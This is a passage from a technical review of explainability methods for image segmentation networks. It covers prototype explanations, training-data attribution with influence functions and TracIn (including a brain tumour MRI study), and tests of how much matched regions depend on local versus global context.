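The remaining gap of nearly 6 points may reflect DenseCRF as well as the differences in pretraining. DenseCRF adjusts the finished label map by comparing pairs of pixels. Chen and colleagues note that DeepLabv2's score includes this step, and the prototype models may have run without it. PiPS does not lower the accuracy of its own network, which follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on any of these scores.

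### Ratings from 26 people

PiPS's developers asked 26 people without a specific background to rate its explanations of crowded Pascal VOC scenes from 1 to 5.

| Question | Mean rating | Median | Meaning of a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prototype similar to elements of the image? | 3.15 | 3 | partially similar |
| Do the prototypes in a row share a coherent theme? | 3.56 | 4 | partially consistent |
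| Is the prototype's feature present in the image? | 3.60 | 4 | hard to tell |

They tested each result against the midpoint of 3 and found all three significantly higher, though similarity only just ($p = 0.043$). The tests appear to treat every rating as independent, because Wilcoxon's signed-rank sum cannot exceed 351 for 26 people with one value per person, and the reported sums run from 3,410.5 to 5,923. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the $p$-values imply, and the result for similarity may not be significant in a test that accounts for this.

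The average participant found the prototypes only slightly more than partially similar to the image, and similarity matters most for an explanation whose message is "this looks like that". Coherence and presence received higher ratings, but it is unknown how participants would have rated the original, unrotated channels. That comparison would show whether training $M$ helped, which a comparison with the midpoint of the scale cannot. Participants also compared segmentations from PiPS and ScaleProtoSeg, but this task compares the underlying networks because PiPS does not change the labels.

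Borycki and colleagues tested EPIC with harder tasks, using 60 people for each of two datasets. In one task, people saw the explanations for a classifier's two highest-scoring classes and had to identify which one it had chosen. They were right 56.8 percent of the time on ImageNet and 55 percent on bird photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another task, they judged whether the classifier was correct. On the bird photographs, they recognised 61.1 percent of the correct predictions but only 29.4 percent of the wrong ones. People may therefore find prototypes of this kind sensible and still be misled by them, and the ratings for PiPS cannot rule that out.

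### Missing tests and the limit to linear classifiers

PiPS's developers have not reported a test that removes the displayed features and checks whether the label changes. Borycki and colleagues ran this kind of test on EPIC using FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts, such as beaks and wings, can be deleted. With a ResNet-50 classifier, EPIC matched the best of the other explanation methods they tried. That result can't be assumed to hold for PiPS, because PiPS uses a different training objective, picks channels differently and explains many labels per image.

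Another useful check would be to train $M$ several times from different starting points. A developer could trust the wheel channel more if it appeared each time than if each run divided the bus differently.

The method suits networks whose last step is a linear classifier applied to each location, as in DeepLabv3, and its developers acknowledge this limit. If the network removed negative values between the rotated channels and the classifier, the −1.41 in the 45-degree example would become 0 and the score would drop from 5 to 2. The developers also expect difficulties with query-based decoders, which predict a set of whole masks and a class for each one.

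They adapted PiPS to point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. On ShapeNet Parts, a dataset of objects such as guitars and mugs with labelled parts, the adapted model matched the published accuracy of the original, with an mIoU of 84.1 percent averaged over classes and 85.6 percent averaged over objects. It displays the most active channel in each predicted part. However, there are more learned layers between those channels and the final scores. If these layers are nonlinear, as is usual, a channel has no single weight for each class, so multiplying activation by weight can no longer measure its contribution.

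## Tracing a predicted region to the training regions that shaped it

A nearest-neighbour search, a stored prototype and a PiPS exemplar can each show a training region that did little to shape the network's weights. To fix a network by correcting its training data, a developer needs to find the regions that influenced its prediction, such as the mislabelled region E in the invented model of cows and horses.

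### Leaving a region out

Influence is defined by an experiment. Train the network on all the data, which gives the weights $\theta$. Then remove one training region $z$, train again to get the weights $\theta_{-z}$, and compare the two losses on the query region $z'$:

$$I(z, z') = L(z';\,\theta_{-z}) - L(z';\,\theta).$$

If the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53 without the region, its influence is 0.03. A region with positive influence is called a proponent, because its presence lowered the loss, and one with negative influence is called an opponent. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so readers have to check the sign convention before interpreting their rankings.

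Removing a whole image from the training set is straightforward, but removing a region can mean two things. The first is leaving the image intact and ignoring the loss on the region's pixels, so that the network no longer learns from their labels but still uses them as context for neighbouring pixels. The second is blanking the pixels out, which also removes the context but leaves a hole that real photographs don't have.

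The loss compares the prediction with a chosen label, and this choice determines what the links explain. If the network labels a cow "horse", the training regions that caused the error are opponents when the loss uses the correct label, "cow", and proponents when it uses "horse". A new image usually has no annotations, so the network's own label is the only one available.

Retraining the model once per region is rarely practical. The brain tumour study described below has 2,070 training slices with up to three kinds of tumour tissue in each, so it could require 6,210 retrainings. At an hour each, these would take more than eight months.

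### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review the derivation. Instead of removing a training example, one gives it a tiny extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss and asks how the best weights would shift:

$$\left.\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta).$$

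The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the loss would change if each weight of the network increased slightly. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how quickly the gradient itself changes. Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated influence is

$$I(z,z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z';\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\theta).$$

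The estimate can be close, as it is for a model with a single weight that predicts the same number everywhere and whose loss is half the squared error. If 100 training values average 3, the model predicts 3, and its loss on a query value of 4 is 0.5. Removing a training value of 6 lowers the prediction to 2.97 and raises the loss by 0.0308. The loss gradient is −1 for the query value and −3 for the removed value, and the Hessian is 1, so the formula estimates the increase as 3/100 = 0.03.

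The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Neither assumption holds for a deep network. The Hessian is also enormous, with 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million weights. In practice, researchers replace it with an approximation that they can always invert, and compute its product with a gradient without writing out the whole matrix. Zhu and Cangelosi note that one common way of computing this product often needs thousands of iterations.

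### TracIn

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the loss during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced it, and it starts from a single training step. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ changes the weights to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z;\theta_t).$$

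For a small step, the loss on the query therefore falls by about

$$L(z';\theta_t) - L(z';\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla L(z';\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps the training example also helps the query. Adding up the steps on each example would divide the total change in the query's loss among the training data. But nobody saves the weights after every step, so TracIn uses a set $C$ of saved checkpoints instead:

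$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t\in C} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z';\theta_t)\cdot \nabla L(z;\theta_t).$$

If the products at two checkpoints are 4 and −3, and the learning rates are 0.1 and 0.01, the score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.01 × (−3) = 0.37. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), the approximation assumes that training uses every example once between checkpoints. Dividing the loss exactly requires updating the model on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training would be far too slow.

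TracIn also measures something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining. It keeps the training data fixed and identifies which examples lowered the loss during training. Suppose the data include two nearly identical video frames of the same horse. Removing one may change almost nothing, because the network learns the same thing from the other, but TracIn credits both.

### Why whole images are too coarse

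A segmentation loss sums contributions from across the image, and so does its gradient. Suppose the query region's gradient is (1, 2) and a training image contains two regions whose gradients point in different directions. With one checkpoint and a learning rate of 1, the scores are as follows.

| Part of the training image | Gradient | TracIn score | Cosine with query gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
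| Region 1 | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.80 |
| Region 2 | (−3, 0) | −3 | −0.45 |
| Whole image | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.32 |

The whole training image looks like a weak proponent because it contains a strong proponent region and a strong opponent region whose influences partly cancel. The same cancellation can occur in the query image, so both images have to be split into regions.

Torda, Ciardiello and colleagues (2024), in *Influence based explainability of brain tumors segmentation in multimodal Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, do this for brain scans. Their network distinguishes three kinds of tumour tissue, namely the necrotic core, the swelling around the tumour (edema) and the enhancing tumour, which lights up after an injection of contrast agent. Everything else is background. The training loss is 1 minus the average Dice score of the three tissues. For tissue $i$, with network probabilities $P$ and annotations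 $G$ of 1 or 0 at each pixel, the standard soft Dice score is

$$D_i = \frac{2\sum_u P_i(u)\,G_i(u)}{\sum_u P_i(u)^2 + \sum_u G_i(u)^2}.$$

The 2024 paper prints the union of the two areas in the denominator, which would give a perfect match a score of 2. An earlier workshop paper, *Tracin in Semantic Segmentation of Tumor Brains in MRI, an Extended Approach* (Torda, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023), gives the form above, with a small constant added to avoid division by zero.

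Inserting this loss into TracIn produces nine products of Dice gradients, one for each pair of tissues. Ordinary TracIn adds them up. Torda and colleagues keep them apart and define a score for each pair of regions:

$$T_{ij}(z_j, z'_i) = \sum_{t \in C} \eta_t\, \nabla D_j(z_j)\cdot \nabla D_i(z'_i).$$

Here $z_j$ is the part of the training slice that the network labels as tissue $j$, and $z'_i$ is the part of the query slice that it labels as tissue $i$. The minus signs in the two losses cancel, so a positive score still indicates a proponent. Each query region gets three scores per training slice, or 6,210 in total.

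### The brain tumour experiment

Torda and colleagues used BraTS19, a public collection of brain scans that specialists annotated for a segmentation challenge. They took the 259 patients with high-grade gliomas, a fast-growing type of brain tumour, and assigned 207 to training and 52 to validation. Each patient had four kinds of magnetic resonance scan, which show different properties of the tissue and were fed to a two-dimensional U-Net as four colour channels. To limit the computation needed for the gradients, the team kept only ten central slices per patient.

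Training lasted 30 epochs, or passes through the data. The first five used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, and the rest used SGD because TracIn assumes it. The checkpoints came from the first five SGD epochs, since gradients shrink as training converges and later checkpoints would be less informative. The U-Net reached validation Dice scores of 0.77 for the necrotic core and 0.87 for each of the other two tissues.

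A pixel belongs to a region only if the network gives its class a probability above 0.8. Torda and colleagues chose this threshold to guard against prediction errors, and report that it mainly removes pixels at the border. But the network's probabilities respond most strongly to changes in the weights when they are near 0.5. With a softmax output, the slope is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.01 at 0.99. The threshold therefore excludes many of the pixels from which the network was still learning. The explanation also leaves out the uncertain edge of a tumour, where a radiologist may have the most questions, and covers the interior, where the predictions are confident.

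Splitting by predicted labels has a similar drawback. If the network missed a patch of tumour that annotators had marked, the patch is not in any of the three regions and has no score of its own, even though it may have strongly affected training.

### Which regions came out as proponents

Torda and colleagues tested the score by computing the influence of the training set on itself, which gives a block of 2,070 by 2,070 scores for each pair of tissues. The scores differ clearly between blocks but are almost uniform within each one, so the method can distinguish edema from necrotic core but not one patient's edema from another's.

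They then looked at the ten strongest proponents of each region, after removing "global explainers", which are training images that tend to rank near the top or bottom for any query. The proponents of the necrotic core and the edema were regions of the same tissue, but those of the enhancing tumour were more often regions of necrotic core.

The exception has two explanations. The network segments the necrotic core worst, so its gradients are large at these checkpoints, which inflates every product. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* describes the same problem with outlying examples. Torda and colleagues also point out that enhancing tumour resembles necrotic core more than edema in the scans.

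The workshop paper has some evidence on this, because it divides each score by the two regions' scores with themselves, which largely removes the effect of gradient size. Scores between different tissues became smaller, but some irregular influence remained between the necrotic core and the enhancing tumour, so gradient size is probably not the whole reason. When the slices were not split into regions, each slice influenced itself strongly, but its scores with other slices from the same patient were of the same order as those with other patients' slices, even though one would expect a patient's ten slices to influence each other most.

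This result is rather disappointing for a radiologist. If the scores within a tissue are nearly equal, the ranking is close to arbitrary, and a list of ten proponents gives little reason to think that those ten cases mattered more than the other two thousand. A radiologist then learns little more from it than that the network learned about edema from examples of edema. Torda and colleagues acknowledge the lack of sensitivity within a tissue and note that other applications could differ.

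More varied images may give more specific results. In *Data Attribution for Segmentation Models*, Tam, Vendrow and Madry applied data attribution to models trained on COCO's everyday photographs. They used the scores to find harmful labelling errors and to select half of the training set. Scores can be good enough for improving a whole dataset in these ways without identifying the cause of a single prediction.

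### Agreement with the feature maps

Torda and colleagues also tested whether their scores agree with what the network computes. The last hidden layer of the U-Net has 64 channels. For each channel, they took the highest activation in the query region, $f'$, and in the training region, $f$, and measured similarity as

$$S = \frac{f' f}{\max(|f'|, |f|)^2}.$$

Activations of 3 and 4 give a similarity of 12/16 = 0.75. They ordered the training regions from strongest proponent to strongest opponent and averaged the similarity at each rank over the test set. For some channels, the average was flat across ranks. For others, it fell steadily from proponents to opponents, or the neutral regions in the middle differed from both groups. They called a channel predictive if it showed either of the last two patterns and its average similarity for the top proponent exceeded 0.65.

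Finally, they switched off one channel at a time and measured the fall in Dice on the validation patients. Dice fell more when they switched off the predictive channels. They call the separation from the other channels significant, but show it only as histograms. They could not connect the predictive channels to anything in the scans that an untrained eye would recognise.

They conclude that the link between score and features "proves the faithfulness" of the explanation. The experiment supports something weaker. The last layer is linear, so the gradient for its weights $w_c$ is a sum of feature vectors,

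$$\nabla_{w_c} L = \sum_u \delta_c(u)\, x_u,$$

where $x_u$ is the last hidden vector at location $u$ and $\delta_c(u)$ is how strongly the loss responds to the class score there. Multiplying two such gradients compares the feature vectors of the two regions. Unless one leaves out the last layer, some agreement between the score and the features is built into TracIn. The test also switches off channels, while a claim of influence concerns training regions. They did not remove the proponents and retrain.

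### From a training image to the pixels that mattered

The region-pair score follows boundaries that the network drew. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the relevant part of a training image without fixing regions in advance. They start from the cosine between the two gradients at the end of training,

$$S(z,z') = \frac{\nabla L(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z';\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z;\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z';\theta)\rVert},$$

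so an example can't rank highly just because its gradient is large. They then differentiate this score with respect to the pixels $x$ of the training image. The result, $\partial S/\partial x$, is a heat map over the training image that shows where a small change would alter the link. To reduce noise, they average the map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image.

The map depends on the query. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlights the person when the query shows a person, and the dog when the query shows a dog. Bacha and George obtained these maps from a ResNet-18 classifier that they had fine-tuned on Pascal VOC.

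The motivating example for the method is a linear model of two inputs, where contributions can be calculated exactly. All training points but one have a second input of 0. If the exception is (0, 2), with a target of 2, and the penalty on the squared weights is 1, the model predicts 2.4 for the query (0, 3). The whole prediction comes from the second input of that one point.

Their map for neural networks measures sensitivity rather than contribution. In the linear example, the gradients of the exceptional point and the query (with its correct target of 3) point in the same direction. Their cosine is at its maximum of 1, so its derivative is zero for both inputs, and the map is blank for the only training point that matters. Cosines between images are usually lower, so the problem should be milder in practice, but pixels in a dark area of the map may still have contributed.

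### Testing the map with one more step

For their main test, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set and held out the rest. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 held-out images with the highest scores, kept only the top-ranked pixels of each, and replaced the other pixels with the dataset's average colour. They then trained the network for one more step on these masked images. They describe this as masking training images and retraining, which makes the test sound larger than it is. The table shows the average change in the loss on the test image, where lower is better, compared with keeping randomly chosen pixels.

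| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Top-ranked pixels | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 | −0.116 to −0.030 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 | −0.215 to −0.108 |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 | −0.164 to −0.068 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.100 to −0.015 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 | −0.057 to +0.016 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 | |

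The top-ranked pixels did better at every level, and clearly better up to 60 percent. The top 10 percent of pixels achieved 72 percent of the full image's effect, but the top 30 percent achieved only 19 percent, so adding relevant pixels made the step less helpful. As in the tests of few-shot models, masked images look unlike anything in the training set. Some of the advantage may also come from keeping pixels in compact patches instead of scattered dots. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 1,000 pairs share 50 test images.

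The test shows that the map finds pixels that matter for one additional training step. The held-out images were not used to train the network, so the test cannot show which pixels shaped the finished network.

### A planted shortcut and a misclassified sheep

One of Bacha and George's case studies comes closer, because they knew the cause in advance. They trained a classifier to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep photographs. The classifier came to rely on the square, and often mislabelled sheep as cows in test images without it. An ordinary heat map of such a test image highlighted the sheep, because the image had no square to highlight. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps over these images highlighted the square. When they varied the share of sheep images with a square, the map's emphasis on the square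 grew as accuracy on sheep fell.

In another case, a classifier labelled a sheep as a dog. The training images that most opposed the correct label were a dalmatian, which looks somewhat like that sheep, and a photograph of a dog with a sheep. In the second image, the map highlighted the dog. These two images plausibly explain the error, but this was not tested by retraining without them.

Both cases involve classifiers. For segmentation, one could replace the loss on the test image with the average loss over a query region $R$,

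$$L_R(\theta) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u\in R} \ell_u(\theta),$$

where $\ell_u$ is the loss at pixel $u$, and differentiate the cosine as before. One could also restrict the training loss to a single region while computing the map over the whole training image. For the cow on the road that a network labelled "horse", the training loss would cover a horse, and the map could show whether the road beneath that horse strengthened the link. This is a possible extension, and it would need its own tests. Each map requires differentiating through a gradient, so it would make sense to compute them only for the few highest-scoring images.

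### Another random seed, other examples

Training twice on the same data produces different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. If the training regions that influence a prediction also differ between these networks, it is unclear in what sense the data explain the prediction.

The best evidence on how stable the scores are for segmentation comes from the workshop paper by Torda and colleagues. They trained the U-Net three times with the same settings and compared the lists of scores by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.74 for the necrotic core, 0.77 for the edema and 0.49 for the enhancing tumour. When they also varied the training data by 10 percent, the averages fell a little further, to 0.61, 0.75 and 0.43. With the network held fixed, mirroring or slightly deforming the images left the scores almost unchanged, with similarities of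 0.95 and 0.93, so most of the instability comes from training.

These figures may overstate the agreement on individual examples. The scores (10, 11) and (11, 10) rank two examples in opposite order, but their cosine similarity is 0.995. When scores are nearly uniform, a similarity of 0.74 can occur even if the lists of top proponents are completely different. Only the pattern of influence between tissues was stable. Torda and colleagues suggest that the examples within a tissue are interchangeable, so each training run can produce an equally good network in a different way.

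Noise affects real leave-one-out retraining as well as the estimates. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat influence as a random quantity with a mean and a spread. They trained small image classifiers repeatedly with and without each training image, and tested whether the image's effect could be distinguished from the variation between runs. The table gives average $p$-values for a two-layer network on MNIST3, which has 150 training images of three digits, and on 500 images from CIFAR-10. High values mean that the effect is hard to distinguish from noise.

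| Dataset | What varied between runs | Actual retraining | TracIn | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST3 | initial weights | 0.331 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST3 | order of the data | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | initial weights | 0.692 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | order of the data | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

With different initial weights, the influence of a typical image is indistinguishable from noise even when it is measured by retraining. The problem is probably worse than the test indicates, because the test treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 networks with 50 others as independent. Influence was also noisier in larger models. On MNIST3, with only the order of the data varying, adding a third layer to the network raised the $p$-value for retraining from 0.025 to 0.370. Segmentation networks are far larger, so influence may be even noisier in them, but nobody has repeated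 the experiment on one.

The gradient cosine, which training feature attribution uses, looks much steadier than the other estimates. Nguyen and colleagues see this as overconfidence, since an estimate shouldn't be steadier than the thing it estimates. In their closest comparison, on MNIST3, no estimate's average correlated with the average effect of retraining. The estimates did correlate with the effect of one additional training step, which Bacha and George's masking test also measures.

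They found that a few pairs of training and test images had a steady effect across runs. Except for the gradient cosine, the estimates tended to be steady for the same pairs as retraining. They advise training several times to find such pairs and trusting the scores only for those pairs.

### Influence on a distribution of networks

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the definition of attribution should include the randomness of training. Training draws one network from a distribution, and removing an example changes that distribution. One can then measure the change in the loss's average, variance or whole distribution. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs, so an explanation based on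 averages would miss that point's effect.

They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". As a rough example, suppose the loss on a query region varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one training region raises its average by 0.01. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $0.1\sqrt{2/n}$, so it takes 800 runs with the region and 800 without it for the effect to be twice the standard error. If removing 20 similar regions together raised the loss by 0.2, two runs with them and two without would be enough. Claims about groups of regions are therefore much easier to check than claims about a single region.

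Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a better justification, which doesn't require a single minimum. Under certain conditions on how training converges, differentiating through the whole training run leads to the influence function formula, except in directions where the loss is flat. This supports using the formula to predict how the distribution of retraining outcomes shifts, even though the formula can't predict any single one.

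### The training run that actually happened

A user may want to understand one particular network rather than a distribution of networks. For example, a radiologist may want to know why the network their hospital uses outlined a tumour as it did. The random choices made in training are part of that network's history, so one can keep the same initial weights and data order, omit an example from one training step, and rerun everything after it.

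Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used this experiment to check a method related to TracIn that also tracks how the effect of a training step carries through later steps. The standard version of this method assumes SGD, but most current models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects depended heavily on the optimizer and the learning rate.

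| Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimate ranks the examples perfectly. Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in all the settings, including two language models. Most of the remaining error came from treating each step as small. That error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the omitted example and the end of training. Fixing the random seed removes the ambiguity about which network to explain, but the estimate can still be poor.

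The results from Deng and colleagues are relevant to the brain tumour study, although they tested neither segmentation nor TracIn itself. In the brain tumour study, the switch to SGD made the formula fit the optimizer at the chosen checkpoints. But those checkpoints come early, with at least 20 epochs still to go, and TracIn ignores how later training changes the effect of a step. The scores also leave out the five epochs with Adam, when the network may have learned much of how to tell tissues apart.

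A developer who expects to need such explanations can save the initial weights, the order of the data and regular checkpoints during training. They can then replay the run without a suspected group of regions and compare the result with a few runs from other seeds. If the label changes in the replay but not in the other runs, the regions affected this network's prediction but might not affect that of another network trained on the same images.

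## What matched regions reveal about local and global structure

A link between two regions does not show what they have in common. Suppose the nearest training region to a brown cow is a brown horse. Both animals have short brown hair and four legs, both stand on a road, and both are in the lower left of their photographs. Any of these similarities could explain why the two vectors are close.

| Basis of the match | What the cow and the horse share | A change that should break the match |
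|---|---|---|
| Texture or colour | short brown hair | smoothing or recolouring the hide |
| Shape | a heavy body on four legs | shuffling blocks of pixels inside the animal |
| Surrounding scene | a road | moving the cow to a meadow |
| Position in the frame | the lower left | shifting the whole photograph |

Texture, colour and shape are local structure because they belong to the region itself, while scene and position are global. A developer who wants to correct an error needs to know which kind the network relied on. Adding photographs of cows on roads would help if the network relied on the road, but much less if it confused two kinds of brown hair.

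The matches alone can't show whether the road around a horse influenced the search. If 80 percent of all horses in the training set stand on roads, a search that ignored the road would still return about eight horses on roads among the ten nearest training regions. Even if the matches included more than that, the cause could be something else, such as a saddle, which horses on roads are more likely to wear.

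### What goes into a vector

A small box around a match doesn't show every pixel that affected the match. As with ProtoPNet's boxes, the receptive field usually extends well beyond the box, even for a PiPS patch or a prototype from ScaleProtoSeg's smallest scale. But not all pixels in the receptive field matter equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the pixels with a non-negligible effect on an output its effective receptive field. They measure the effect of pixel $v$ on output $y$ by the derivative $\partial y/\partial x_v$, which is how fast the output changes with the pixel's value.

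Pixels near the centre have more effect because more paths lead from them to the output. Take a single row of pixels and layers that each add up pairs of neighbours. After four layers, an output depends on five pixels, which reach it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. With more layers, the numbers approach a bell curve. If each layer averages $k$ neighbours, the standard deviation of the curve after $n$ layers is

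$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

With $k = 3$, a stack of 20 layers has a receptive field 41 pixels wide and an effective receptive field with a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the figures are 161 and 7.3. Quadrupling the depth makes the receptive field about four times as wide but only doubles the width of the effective receptive field.

Luo and colleagues also measured a convolutional network that segments street scenes and has a receptive field of 505 by 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards, when it covered roughly 7 percent of the receptive field's area. In such a network, a small box still cannot contain most of the pixels with a strong individual effect, but a larger one could.

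However, the measure can understate the importance of the scene because it evaluates one pixel at a time. The branch of DeepLabv3 that averages the whole image gives each location a weight of only 1/4,096 on a 64 by 64 grid. Changing one location therefore barely affects the average, but replacing a road with a meadow changes thousands of locations at once.

In each attention layer of a transformer, a location receives a weighted average of vectors from across the image, with weights that depend on the image's content. Information from distant pixels can therefore reach it without passing through many layers. *SegFormer* (2021), which introduced a widely used segmentation transformer, compares the model's effective receptive fields with those of DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network, averaged over 100 Cityscapes images. DeepLabv3+'s field was relatively small even at the encoder's deepest stage,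 while SegFormer's was local in the early stages and reached far across the image in the last one.

The SegFormer paper also tested the same simple decoder with several encoders on ADE20K. mIoU was 34.7 percent with ResNet-50, a convolutional encoder, and 45.4 percent with a SegFormer encoder of about the same size. The paper attributes the gap to the receptive field, although the encoders differ in other ways too.

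The area a transformer draws on also varies within an image. *Segmenter* (2021) reports that in another segmentation transformer, patches on small things such as a lamp or a cow attend mainly to nearby patches, while patches on a bed, grass or road attend widely. Two boxes of the same size can therefore represent very different amounts of context.

Whether a network is convolutional or a transformer is only a rough guide to how local or global its features are, so one has to test the particular network and layer. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), a study of object retrieval, found that features from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also depend on an object's surroundings. The effective receptive field of ConvNeXt's deep layers covers much of the image.

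### Moving the region and comparing its matches

A direct way to test whether a match depends on the surroundings is to change them and repeat the search:

1. Find the ten training regions nearest to the query region in its original image.
2. Cut the region out with a tight crop, run the crop through the network, and search again.
3. Paste the region into a different scene, run that image, and search again.
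4. Count how many of the original ten matches remain each time.

The index of training vectors stays the same throughout. Here are invented results for the cow on the road in two networks.

| Version of the query | Original matches kept, network A | Original matches kept, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tight crop | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pasted into a meadow | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pasted onto a different road | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

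For network A, the cow alone produces nearly the same list, so the matches depend on something inside the region, which could be texture, colour or shape. Network B's matches seem to depend on the road. Showing the cow alone changes eight of the ten matches, and so does placing it on a meadow, but pasting it onto another road changes only two. That last image has similar seams and mismatched lighting, so network B is unlikely to be reacting badly to any altered image.

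The last row is needed because cropping changes much more than the context. If the cow is 128 pixels wide and the network takes images 512 pixels wide, enlarging the crop to fill the input makes every hair four times as coarse. On a grid with one location per 8 pixels, the cow now covers 64 locations across instead of 16. The network may never have been trained on a cow at that scale. Leaving the crop at its original size avoids this, but puts the image border, where many networks fill in zeros, right next to the cow.

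Cropping an image removes a patch's surroundings and also changes its position. *ResVision* (2026) compares vectors for the same patch in a complete image and in crops of different widths, using 50 images and a model that answers questions about pictures. At the first stage, before the model mixes information between patches, the vectors were identical. After the contextual layers, they differed more as the crop narrowed, and more still when the model assigned positions relative to the crop. A single tight crop therefore can't separate the effect of losing context from the effect of changing position.

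Painting everything except the cow grey preserves its size and position, but gives it an unnaturally clear outline, which may strengthen a match based on shape. Pasting the cow into another photograph looks more natural, but the new scene may be implausible, such as a cow in the sky, or contain its own cues, and either could affect the match. Using several scenes of each type reduces the risk that one odd composite decides the result.

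Two further checks help interpret the count. The tenth and eleventh matches may be almost equally similar to the query, so even a slight change in brightness could swap them. Running the test with such a harmless change shows how many matches normally survive. The count can also be misleadingly high if a few training regions lie close to every query, because the search could then return the same ten regions for every cow and keep all ten after any change. Measuring how much the lists for different cows overlap would detect this.

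*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* divides each network's retrieval accuracy on objects alone by its accuracy on full images. This ratio can be misleading. The network MAE ranked in the middle only because its accuracy on full images was the lowest, at 24.1 percent. The study also restored the surroundings gradually, and no network regained its full accuracy until a substantial part of them was back. Widening the crop in steps would be a useful addition to the test here, since it would show how much of the scene a match needs.

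No published study appears to use matched training regions to measure how much a segmentation network relies on local and global structure. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* comes closest, but it measures whether retrieval finds the right object, not which training regions explain a label. The evidence below comes from matching a user-supplied reference image, erasing parts of an image, and training or testing networks on altered images. These methods can help check an interpretation of training matches, but they don't replace a direct test using matched training regions.

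### Matches that follow position

Regions can match because of their position in the image, even when they have nothing else in common. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) reports this in DINOv3, a network that learned from unlabelled images. The INSID3 method, one of the few-shot models discussed earlier, compares the DINOv3 vectors of a reference image and a target image without further training.

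Maps of how similar each patch of the target was to a marked point in the reference usually highlighted the right object. They also highlighted patches at the same position in the frame as the marked point, whatever those patches showed. This positional effect was strongest in uniform backgrounds, where there was little content to outweigh position.

To remove it, Cuttano and colleagues run an image of pure random noise through DINOv3. The noise shows no objects, so they take the regular structure in its feature map as an estimate of the effect of position. If the rows of the matrix $F^{\text{noise}}$ are the vectors of the patches, singular value decomposition writes it as

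$$F^{\text{noise}} = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are directions in feature space, ordered by how much of the matrix they account for. They collect the first 500 columns in a matrix $B$ and remove those directions from the features of both images:

$$\tilde{F} = F\,(I - BB^\top).$$

The projection needs to be computed only once.

In an invented example, the first two numbers of each vector describe content and the third describes horizontal position. The query is a cow's flank on the left of the frame, with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). A cow's flank on the right of another image has the vector (0.6, 0, −0.8), and a patch of sky on the left has (0, 0.3, 0.8). The query's cosine similarity is −0.28 to the other cow and 0.75 to the sky. Without the third number, the similarities are 1 to the cow and 0 to the sky.

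Cuttano and colleagues measured the effect on SPair-71k, a dataset of image pairs with annotated corresponding points. They scored matching by the percentage of points it placed within a set normalised distance of the correct location.

| Network | Within 0.10, original | Within 0.10, corrected | Within 0.20, original | Within 0.20, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 43.8 | 45.7 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
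| DINOv3, base | 45.0 | 50.0 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
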